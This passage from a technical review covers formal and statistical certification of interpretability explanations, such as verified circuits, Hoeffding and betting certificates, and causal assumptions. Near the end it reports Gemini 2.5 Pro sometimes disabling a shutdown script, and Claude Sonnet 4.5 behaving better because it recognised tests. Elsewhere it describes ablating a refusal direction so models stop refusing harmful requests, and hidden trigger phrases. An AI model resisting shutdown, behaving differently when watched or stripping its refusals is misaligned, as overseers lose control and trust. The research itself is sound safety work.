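| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Aircraft position on a runway (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the verified circuits were robust by construction, because the search rejected any removal that the verifier could not verify as safe. Finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for a sampled circuit.

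The baseline is weak because the sampled search used only three images per circuit and never tried altered copies of them. The results show that agreement on three images often does not hold on near-identical ones. A search that also tried a few hundred altered copies might have come much closer to the verified circuits.

The results also depend on the criterion and the size of the region. The main test for digits required the circuit's logit for the correct digit to be within 2 of the network's. When the test instead required the correct digit to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, with an average of 5 neurons against 12 for the verified ones. As the largest change allowed per pixel rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average verified circuit for digits grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and a circuit that includes most of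 the network explains little, even with a proof.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Verification takes a circuit and asks whether it always agrees with the network. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address instead the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they redrew the prompts for a circuit search. Their method works with any search program and needs no verifier, so they could apply it to GPT-2 small as well as to image networks. With their default settings for images, it has three steps:

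1. It makes 1,000 random versions of the dataset, deleting each example with probability 0.6.
2. It runs the circuit search on each version.
3. It certifies a component as inside the circuit if more than 95% of runs would include it, and as outside if more than 95% would exclude it. It abstains on the rest and leaves them out of the circuit.

With deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, the guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

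$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

The default values give $r=1$. Each run omits a given example with probability 0.6, and replacing that example does not affect the runs that omit it. The share of runs that include a given component can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, which is still a majority. Because the shares are estimated from 1,000 runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Deleting more examples per run allows a larger $r$, up to 59 in the paper's experiments, but leaves each search with less data.

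This argument guarantees only that a majority vote over the runs would be the same on the edited dataset. The theorem in *Certified Circuits* makes the stronger claim that the 95% rule would also give the same result. Suppose a search includes a certain attention head unless one unusual prompt is present. Without that prompt, every run includes the head and the rule certifies it. Adding the prompt lowers the share to 60% of runs, so the rule abstains, even though the majority vote still includes the head.

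On the indirect-object task, the best certified circuit used 13% of GPT-2 small's connections and the best ordinary circuit used 30%. Both chose the right name every time. This suggests many of the ordinary circuit's connections were there because of the particular prompts.

Stability does not show that a circuit is faithful. A program that returns the same attention head for every dataset is perfectly stable, and a search with a systematic bias will repeat its error in run after run. Anani and colleagues measure, but do not prove, how well their circuits preserve performance. A faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes, and their image results suggest that these circuits do not. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The researchers built each circuit for one class and tested it only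 on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would be right on every crocodile image.

### Inputs that settle the output

A sufficient set of input features, such as those that *FAME* computes, is also called a sufficient reason. In the strictest version, the other features can take any values at all. For a language model that always writes its most probable token $f(x)$, a set $S$ of token positions in prompt $x$ is a sufficient reason if

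$$f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every }z$$

Here $z$ is any other prompt of the same length, which supplies the tokens at all positions outside $S$.

Checking this definition by trying every case is infeasible. Ten free tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 allow $128{,}000^{10}\approx10^{51}$ combinations, which would take about $4\times10^{34}$ years to test at a billion model runs per second. The definition is also very strict for text, because ten free tokens can spell out an instruction to answer differently. For a model that follows instructions, a sufficient reason might therefore have to include nearly the whole prompt.

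The closest result for transformers is a proof that a long enough fixed string can prevent the rest of the prompt from changing the next token. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) call a model overwhelmed by a string if the next token is the same whatever text, up to a given length, appears between the string and a fixed final token. Their program calculates an upper limit $W$ on how much any logit can vary as this free text changes. It then runs the model on one version of the prompt and measures the gap between the two highest logits. If $W$ is less than half the gap, the top token can't change, because at worst the highest logit falls by $W$ and another rises by $W$.

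The limit comes mostly from attention. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so a longer fixed string usually leaves less attention for the free text. The program computes an upper bound on the free text's share of attention and tracks its effect through the rest of the layer. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the fixed string's length plus the cube of the free text's length, instead of exponentially.

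Stambler and colleagues tested this on a single-layer transformer trained on news articles. The experiments cover only reorderings of one free text, either a line from *Hamlet* or a sentence from *The Old Man and the Sea*. Reordering leaves the averages used in normalisation unchanged, which makes the limits much tighter. For some fixed strings of up to 500 tokens, including one that repeated the words "what is it", the program proved that no reordering could change the next token.

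These proofs cover one generated token. To extend them, the researchers added each new token to the fixed string and ran the program again. The proofs continued to hold for the *Hamlet* line with a repeated or random fixed string, but failed after a few tokens with the longer free text or with news sentences as the fixed string. The method extends in principle to models with more layers, but Stambler and colleagues report that the limits become too loose to be useful.

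### How hard the general problem is

Some of these limits come from current tools, and others are mathematical. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations*, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree. For neural networks, it is hard for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class above NP. Roughly, this is because even checking that a given set of features is sufficient is a hard verification problem.

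A similar obstacle applies to circuits. Checking whether the empty circuit, whose output is constant, stays within $\delta$ of a network over a region is an ordinary verification problem. Checking proposed circuits is therefore at least as hard as verification in general, and a search for a circuit has to repeat the check many times.

The theory is even less encouraging for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder accepts any input. Encoders are similar to the decoders that most language models use. The problem is undecidable in the idealised setting that theorists usually study, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every encoder. It becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, which real computers use, but in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out any polynomial-time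 algorithm.

These worst-case results rule out a general method that is always fast and always gives an answer. They do not show that any particular language model is impossible to verify. A deployed model has a maximum input length and finite precision, so an exhaustive check would eventually finish.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) verifies programs rather than transformers themselves. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small language that can express many of the patterns transformers learn. A C-RASP program can recognise balanced brackets, for example, by counting opening and closing brackets and checking that the closing ones never get ahead. The researchers translate programs into a form that existing verification tools accept, which lets them prove that two programs always agree. Learning and verifying a program took at most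 five minutes in each of their benchmarks. But they learn the programs from examples, not from a network's weights, so a proof about a program applies to a trained transformer only if someone also proves that the two agree.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) stays closer to a real language model by modifying one the size of GPT-2. It removes normalisation after training and replaces selected attention heads with programs. It then verifies a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks, over a stated set of 1,280 prompts. Running every prompt could also check a set that small, and the proof applies to the altered model, not the original.

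### Regions of words and causal claims

Pixels vary continuously, so the region around an image contains other possible images. Words are discrete, so although a verifier could use a region around a token's embedding, almost none of the points in it would correspond to a real token, as with the path that Integrated Gradients follows. A region large enough to reach another word would contain far more of these impossible inputs, and a failure on any one of them would prevent the proof.

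A list of permitted words for each position is closer to what people might type than a continuous region is. Five synonyms at each of ten positions give about 10 million prompts, few enough to run one by one on a small model. Thirty positions give about $10^{21}$, which is too many to run, so a verifier is needed. Continuous regions make more sense for activations inside the network, where patching, steering and rounding can produce values that no prompt does.

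Agreement over a region is a limited causal claim. An input-robust circuit comes with a proof that intervening to set everything outside the circuit to $\alpha$ changes the output by at most $\delta$ for every input in the region. This is stronger than the usual evidence from a sample of prompts, but it doesn't show that removing the circuit would destroy the behaviour, and it doesn't cover interventions on the circuit's own parts. For example, the proof could not distinguish the two descriptions of the network with neurons $E$ and $B$, because both refer to the same circuit. Similarly, a sufficient reason covers every change to the free tokens but none to the tokens in the reason, and other sets of tokens may also be sufficient.

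The paired encoding could in principle check what a circuit's parts do by verifying interchange interventions. The first copy would run on the source input and the second on the base input, and the forbidden outputs would be those that differ from the algorithm's prediction. A successful proof would establish perfect interchange intervention accuracy for every pair of inputs in the region, whereas current methods estimate accuracy from a sample. The proof would still depend on the alignment map, which would have to be too simple to carry out the algorithm's computation itself.

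## Statistical certificates for explanations of language models

Verifiers can prove a claim for every input in a region, but the bounds they can prove for full-sized language models are too loose to be useful. Sampling is more practical. An evaluator runs the model on randomly drawn inputs and uses the results to bound an average, with a small chance that the bound is wrong. In 2026, researchers published several methods of this kind for explanations of real language models.

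### An average over stated experiments

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, starts by writing the score of an intervention experiment as an average:

$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal D\times\Pi}\big[Y(X,I)\big],\qquad 0\le Y\le 1$$

Here $X$ is an input drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the result of one run. If $Y$ is 1 when the network does what an algorithm predicts after a swap and 0 otherwise, $\theta$ is the interchange intervention accuracy. If $Y$ is the share of the original behaviour that a patch restores, $\theta$ is the average recovery. To use the formula, the evaluator must state which prompts and interventions the score covers.

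If the evaluator draws $n$ pairs independently and their average score is $\hat\theta$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\theta-\theta|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad\text{so an error of at most }\varepsilon\text{ requires}\quad n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln(2/0.05)\approx3.69$. Keeping the error within 0.05 takes $3.69/0.005\approx738$ runs, and keeping it within 0.01 takes about 18,400. These numbers don't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts, so the method works where exhaustive checking fails.

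### Checking results before the end

The calculation assumes that the evaluator fixes $n$ in advance. In practice, people often check the results as they arrive and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. With ordinary 95% intervals based on the normal curve, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance that at least one interval misses the true value from 5% to about 19%.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size $n$, such that with 95% probability every interval contains the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop sampling at any time, for any reason. Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among the sample sizes by using $\delta_n=6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ in Hoeffding's inequality. The shares add up to $\delta$ because $\sum 1/n^2=\pi^2/6$. Dividing $\delta$ this way widens the intervals, so that after 2,000 runs the margin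 is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance.

A second version, based on betting, is usually much narrower. For each candidate average $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every run by

$$1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)$$

where the gambler chooses $\lambda_t$ before seeing the result. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore rule out any $m$ for which it does. Suppose every run scores 0.972 and the gambler bets against $m=0.90$ with $\lambda=1/2$, the most Asiaee's method allows. The stake grows by 3.6% per run and passes 20 after 85 runs. Hoeffding's inequality needs far more because it ignores how little the scores vary.

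### Searching for failures

An evaluator who finds a failure may want to try more interventions like it, but a plain average would then overestimate the failure rate. Asiaee solves this by drawing interventions from a mixture, $q_t=(1-\alpha)\Pi+\alpha\tilde q_t$, where $\tilde q_t$ gives more probability to suspected failures, and weighting each result by $\Pi(I)/q_t(I)$. The weighted average still estimates $\theta$, and no weight exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$, so a few extreme weights cannot dominate it.

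For example, suppose 1% of interventions always break an explanation and the rest never do. If $\alpha=0.3$ and the search has found the bad ones, 30.7% of the runs fail. Weighting each failure by $0.01/0.307\approx0.033$ brings the estimate back to 1%.

A search that learned from past failures gave no clear advantage over ordinary sampling in Asiaee's tests on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. To show that a poor simplification of the network scored below 0.70, ordinary sampling took a median of 88 runs and the search took 118. To certify a good simplification at 0.90, ordinary sampling took 1,217 runs and the search took 3,800. The first test was easy for ordinary sampling because almost half of all interventions failed, and a search can help more when failures are rare.

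### Results for GPT-2 small

Asiaee also certified five circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Each run restored a circuit's original activations in a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the logit difference came back, counting values below 0 as 0 and above 1 as 1. The table gives the number of runs needed to certify each level of average recovery at 95% confidence, with a limit of 2,000:

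| Attention heads | Average recovery | Runs to certify 0.90 (Hoeffding) | Runs to certify 0.90 (betting) | Runs to certify 0.95 (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 runs, the margins were about 0.005 with betting and 0.070 with Hoeffding. Betting therefore reduces the computation enough for certification to be routine for a model of this size.

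The certificates do not identify the circuit, since all five pass at 0.95. High recovery also does not show that a circuit works with everything else ablated, or that the model needs it. Restoring three heads that carry the answer should bring the answer back whether or not backup heads could also supply it. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 also changes the estimand. If a patch restored 150% of the behaviour on half the prompts and 50% on the other half, the ordinary average would be 100%, but the certified average would be 75%. Asiaee states that the method solves the problem of estimating a causal quantity, but does not determine whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

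### The same explanation under other interventions

A certificate also covers only the interventions in $\Pi$. Asiaee's evidence on this comes from the digit network, not from GPT-2 small. One simplification merged a layer's 512 units into 256. The simplified network agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each merged unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A 0.95 certificate could therefore be correct for the 10% swap rate, and a reader who did not check $\Pi$ would wrongly expect it to hold at 50%.

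Changing the intervention can also change which explanation looks better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of automatically discovered circuits and measures how often the one with the better faithfulness score performs worse on new prompts. For one set of circuits, this happened in 24.4% of comparisons when the test used resampled activations and in 46.2% when it used average activations. More runs would not correct these rankings, because they would only make the estimate of the same score more precise.

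The problem extends to scores for prompt tokens. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests whether the highest-scoring 20% of tokens preserve a model's prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. For a Llama 3.2 model judging how two sentences are logically related, tokens chosen by attention beat 86.4% of the random sets when the researchers deleted the other tokens, but 42.6%, which is worse than chance, when they replaced the other tokens with tokens from different examples. Across seven models and four English tasks, the choice between deletion and replacement changed whether attention passed the test in 5 of 28 cases. This kind of test can show that scores are better than random ones, but it does not bound their accuracy.

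### Bounding a model's loss through its features

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) ask whether sparse-autoencoder features preserve enough information to support a bound on the original model's loss. They build a proxy for the model by replacing the activations at one layer with a reconstruction from 64 features and running the later layers as usual.

The loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability given to each actual next token. It has no upper limit, because $p$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's probabilities with a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, the loss then lies between about 1 and 18 bits, a range of $\Delta\approx17$ bits. The bound follows in three steps:

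1. The model's loss $R(M)$ is at most the proxy's loss plus $\epsilon$, the average absolute gap between the two losses.
2. A restricted proxy $h_G$ uses only a pool $G$ of features that appeared in separate calibration text. On a share $\eta$ of inputs, the full proxy uses a feature outside the pool, and the two proxies' losses can differ by up to $\Delta$. On all other inputs they are equal. The full proxy's loss is therefore at most $R(h_G)+\Delta\eta$.
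3. Together, these give

$$R(M)\le R(h_G)+\epsilon+\Delta\eta$$

The researchers estimate each term on new text and add a Hoeffding margin to it. With 10,000 sequences, the margins total about 0.75 bits. This table shows the results for four layers of Llama-3-8B, with all losses in bits:

| Layer | Proxy loss | Gap | Inputs with a missing feature | Bound without sampling margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
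| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 |

A program that gave every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 16.97 bits. A bound above this figure is vacuous, because it doesn't show that the model is better than uniform guessing. The bounds for layers 4 and 16 are vacuous however much text the researchers use, and the bound for layer 4 exceeds the largest loss the model could have. At layer 30, the bound is 7.92 bits, including the margins for 10,000 sequences.

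A tight bound requires enough calibration text. With 280,000 tokens instead of 2.24 million, 24.7% of inputs used a feature missing from layer 30's pool, and the bound rose to 12.05 bits. Later layers do better partly because their reconstructions are more accurate and partly because the rest of the network amplifies the remaining errors less. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer made little difference.

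Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that the model's loss can be bounded without features. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the measured loss of about 5.3 bits gives a bound of 5.50 bits with the same 10,000 sequences. They use the looser bound to test the features, but the test is easy to pass because the bound only has to be non-vacuous. The proxy's loss is close to the model's loss plus the gap, so the bound counts the gap twice. Ignoring missing features and sampling margins, it is non-vacuous (below 16.97 bits) as long as the gap is less than about 5.8 bits. Layer 20 passes, although its proxy and the model agree on the most probable token only 36% of the time. A bound on the gap alone would be more informative about the features. At layer 30, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap at about 1.1 bits.

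These results do not show that individual features have causal meaning. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal randomly reassigned the features' activation values to other features, which greatly increased the gap. The proxy therefore depends on which features are active, but they note that this would also be true of a proxy built from features that nobody could interpret. Two autoencoders with different features could also have equally good bounds.

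*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) selects features that help predict a label, such as a text's sentiment, with a guaranteed limit on the expected share of false discoveries among them. It compares features with synthetic copies, called knockoffs, that imitate their statistical patterns but carry no extra information about the label. The guarantee concerns association, so a selected feature may have no effect on what the model writes.

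### The cost of certifying a circuit's size

Asiaee's certificates concern a circuit that someone has already chosen. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies claims about all possible circuits, such as "some set of at most two heads is enough" or "no single head is enough". To test a set of attention heads, the paper takes their outputs at the last token of one prompt and inserts them into a run on another. The set is enough if the model then favors the first prompt's answer more than a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%.

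They prove a lower limit on the number of runs that any such certificate needs on average. If $a$ is the permitted chance of certifying a false claim, the limit is $\ln(1/a)/D^*$, where $D^*$ measures how much one run helps to distinguish the model from the most similar one for which the claim is false. For a single candidate set with success rate $p$ and threshold $\tau$,

$$D^*=p\ln\frac{p}{\tau}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}$$

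With $\tau=0.9$ and $a=0.05$, a set that succeeds 95% of the time takes at least 179 runs to certify. At 91% it takes about 5,200, and at 90.1% about 540,000. The number of runs grows as the success rate approaches the threshold, so a true claim can take too many runs to establish.

He and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on tasks involving indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Before running the certificate, they recorded each claim and a predicted range for the number of runs it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of attention heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 runs each. The number of runs fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. Finding the candidate sets took far more computation, about 8 million interventions on stored activations.

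Showing that no smaller set works takes more runs than showing that a set is sufficient, because the evaluator has to rule out every smaller set. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 runs, and testing all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. In 6 of 16 combinations of model and task, the evaluator found a sufficient set and ruled out every smaller one, which certified the exact size of the smallest sufficient set.

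The usual alternative is to test every candidate on a batch of prompts and report any that passes. When the best candidate was actually half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure wrongly reported a sufficient set 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. With many candidates near the threshold, one of them is likely to pass by luck.

Even when the size of a sufficient set is certified, other sets of the same size may also work. He and colleagues checked for this separately in five retrained versions of GPT-2 small by testing every pair of heads on 2,048 pairs of indirect-object prompts, and found exactly one sufficient pair in each model. These circuits are much smaller than Wang and colleagues' because the test covers only heads that deliver the answer at the last token, not those that compute it earlier.

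A certificate for one model also does not carry over to another trained in the same way. In ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seeds, accuracy on the indirect-object task was between 91% and 99%. Two of the models needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining model, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set found had five heads.

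### Rare inputs and longer texts

Every certificate described here covers only the distribution that the evaluator sampled. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used 32-token passages of English web text. When they remeasured the bounds on text with 15% of its tokens replaced at random, the bounds stayed below the loss of uniform guessing, but the bounds became vacuous on sequences of random tokens.

Rare inputs are a harder problem. If a secret phrase that changes a model's behaviour appears in one prompt in a million, 18,400 random prompts have a 98% chance of missing it. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a general version of this result for classifiers. They take two models that differ only in how they use one input, which is always zero in the test data. On that data, the models match on accuracy, calibration and every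 other measure based on their predictions, but one of them fails when the input becomes nonzero after deployment.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certification must also examine how a model computes its predictions, for instance by measuring the slope of its output with respect to each input. The slope would reveal the difference in a linear model, but it can fail to do so in a neural network. If the unused input $v$ affects the output only through $\mathrm{ReLU}(v-0.5)$, the slope at $v=0$ is also zero. Swapping activations between test inputs would miss the difference too, because $v$ is zero in all of them.

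For longer texts, an evaluator could treat each generated passage as one run, score it between 0 and 1, and still need only 738 runs for an error of 0.05. But a certificate for one token doesn't extend to a passage, because once an intervention changes a token, the model continues from a prefix that the certificate's prompts may not represent.

He et al. come closest to certifying generated text, in an experiment on refusals. They counted a reply as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase. For five models, 120 to 200 runs were enough to certify that removing one direction from the activations prevents refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests. On 572 such requests, the models refused 65% to 91% before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. The score depends only on whether a refusal phrase appears, so the certificate would be the same whether the models answered the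 requests or wrote nonsense.

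## Proposed requirements for a causally sound explanation

A certificate can show that removing one direction from a model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, but not whether that direction represents harmfulness, a decision to refuse, or something else that refusals depend on. In 2026, several researchers proposed rules for inferring an explanation from a measured effect.

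### Stating the question and the remaining rivals

Joshi and colleagues ask anyone who makes a claim about a model's internals to state the estimand, the class of interventions that would measure it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. Their refusal example shows what evidence at each causal level does not determine.

A classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations even if the layer does not compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Setting the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$ tests their effect directly. The quantity to estimate is the difference between $P(\text{refusal}\mid do(h=\tilde h))$ and the ordinary refusal rate. Even if the difference is clear, other mechanisms may also produce refusals, and the effect may not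 persist under a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). At the counterfactual level, an activation change that would have produced a refusal on one prompt may not do so on another.

The refusal direction also illustrates an equivalence class of explanations. Removing the direction should change the model's answer about whether a request is harmful if the direction represents harmfulness, but not if it represents only the decision to refuse. Until someone runs this test, both explanations remain in the class.

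How small the class has to be depends on how the explanation will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a two-way classifier works even if the recovered features are an invertible linear mixture of the true ones. Steering requires the right subspace, and editing a single fact requires the right individual features. In the surrogate-model framework, researchers similarly choose which questions an explanation must answer.

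Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist that compares the level of a claim with the level of its evidence, but claims are hard to classify consistently. The checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, while the codebook they used for their count of 186 claims treated "encodes" as counterfactual. The share of claims flagged as possibly overstated also depended on the procedure. It was 53.5% when Claude Opus 4.5 worked interactively with human oversight, and 41.9% when the same model used a single fixed prompt. Writing out the estimand is therefore safer than inferring it from a verb.

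### What causal representation learning can recover

Causal representation learning studies when data are enough to recover the variables that produced them. It assumes that hidden variables $c$, such as a text's topic and sentiment, generate the observations through an unknown function, $x=g(c)$. It usually aims to recover the variables up to reordering and rescaling.

Accurate reconstruction is not enough. Suppose an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$ reconstruct a network's activations well. For any invertible function $a$, the encoder $a^{-1}\circ r$ and the decoder $q\circ a$ do exactly as well, because

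$$q\big(a(a^{-1}(r(x)))\big)=q(r(x))$$

The second pair could mix topic and sentiment in every feature. Preferring sparse features excludes some mixtures but does not by itself guarantee a unique answer. Researchers need further evidence or assumptions, such as interventions on the hidden variables, data in which the variables change in different combinations, or limits on the form of $g$.

Sparse shift autoencoders (Joshi et al., 2025) learn from the differences between the activations for pairs of texts. Suppose a change of sentiment adds (1, 1) to two activations and a change of topic adds (1, −1). If some pairs differ only in sentiment and others only in topic, the differences lie along two lines, and the method can recover both. If every pair changes sentiment and topic by the same amount, every difference is a multiple of (2, 0), so one feature describes all the data and more such pairs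 will not separate the concepts.

Many results for language models are weaker than this. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), work on linear representations identifies a subspace that contains the concepts but does not identify each concept separately. The paper adds that weaker identifiability can be enough for a particular task.

Recovering a variable also does not show that the model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two common checks. Control tasks give words random labels to see how much of a classifier's success comes from memorising words. Removal tests delete the direction that the classifier found and measure the change in the model's performance. Causal representation learning can supply the variables for an explanation, but researchers still have to intervene on those variables to measure their effects.

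### Disclosing assumptions

Economists who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions that let them infer it from their data. Lin and Liu want researchers who study model internals to do the same. Under this protocol, researchers would state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and how the evidence supports it. In the main text, they would list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

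To see how far current practice is from the proposed requirements, one person coded ten selected papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. The other four stated none. Five papers used a success score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately explaining why the score identifies a cause.

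In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections. However, they read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, and an abstract could hardly contain such a section. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions (kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The audit of ten papers is better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately, so its results can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole field.

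Their list of assumptions is more useful than the counts:

| Method | What it assumes | Why the usual score does not test this |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components cover every causal pathway, patching activates no dormant ones, and the output score captures the behaviour | The effect may pass through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own units, each stands for one indivisible concept, and none that matter are missing | Steering with a feature shows that it matters, not that the division into features is right |
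| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention, and the search finds genuine matches | A false match can also score well |
| Probing with ablation | The concept occupies a small part of the network, ablation removes all of it, and the change in behaviour reflects that concept | If nothing changes, the concept may simply be spread out |

Some of these assumptions have already failed. As Lin and Liu report, a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

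Lin and Liu criticise the indirect-object paper for not stating the assumptions behind its circuit. This is slightly unfair, because Wang and colleagues tested completeness, found large gaps and reported the backup heads. Under the protocol, they would also have explicitly stated how those failures limit the causal claim.

### Controls that remove the variable

When a model's explanation omits a variable that changed its answer, the computation behind the explanation may still have used that variable. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims that it did. Researchers should repeat each procedure with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the variable's identity, and count only the excess over the control as evidence.

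The experiments added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then fixed the answer and asked each model to explain it. The explanations credited the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. Three common kinds of evidence seemed to show that the models used the cue internally while explaining, but none passed its control:

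| Apparent evidence | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry much of the cue's effect on the explanation | Random components of the same type and layer | The chosen components carried 1.85 times as much, below the preset minimum of 2 |
| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Activations from a run in which the expert chose another option | The effects were almost equal, at 0.194 and 0.189 |
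| In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a direction that predicts the cue changes the explanation | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels | The control reproduced 61–76% of the effect |

The last control is particularly useful. The direction predicted the cue very well ($R^2=0.95$), and removing it had a clearly larger effect than removing a random direction with similar geometry. A researcher who used only the random direction as a control would have accepted the result. But removing the predictive direction had only about 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue in the prompt.

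A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests, but the edits along its cue direction were about three times as large as those in one control and about twelve times as large as those in the other, which could explain why it passed. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's fixed answer, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

Eftekharizadeh treats a failed control as "not established" rather than as proof that the cue had no effect on the explanation. That caution is justified here because the third test changed one direction at one token position and left the sentence about the expert in the prompt, where the model could still use it.

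### Is the true causal model necessary?

*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they neglect the ground truth, the causal model of the system being explained. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions, ranging from what generates the data to why a decision would have been different for another input. According to two theorems in the paper, the true structural causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering all six accurately.

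Much of this follows from the definitions. An accurate answer is defined as the one the true model gives, so having the true model is sufficient. The proof of necessity assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Karimi presents the true model as an ideal to approximate, and accepts that correlations may be enough to detect patterns or biases. For a language model, the weights already supply the true model, and the theorems do not establish which simplifications of it are acceptable.

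*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, instead recommends judging methods by whether they help with a concrete task that tracks a larger safety goal. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

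An explanation can sometimes be tested without examining the model's internals. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied.

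These cases are a strong argument against requiring a unique mechanism. If two explanations predict the same outcomes in every situation a developer will face, choosing between them has no practical value. Searching for a complete mechanism also takes time. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found that better reconstruction scores were weak evidence of usefulness. A practical test was more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on the learned features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

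The pragmatic approach is still causal, because subtracting a direction and rewriting a prompt are interventions, and the rates of misbehaviour and compliance are clear estimands. The disagreement with Joshi and colleagues is about how many rival explanations researchers need to exclude.

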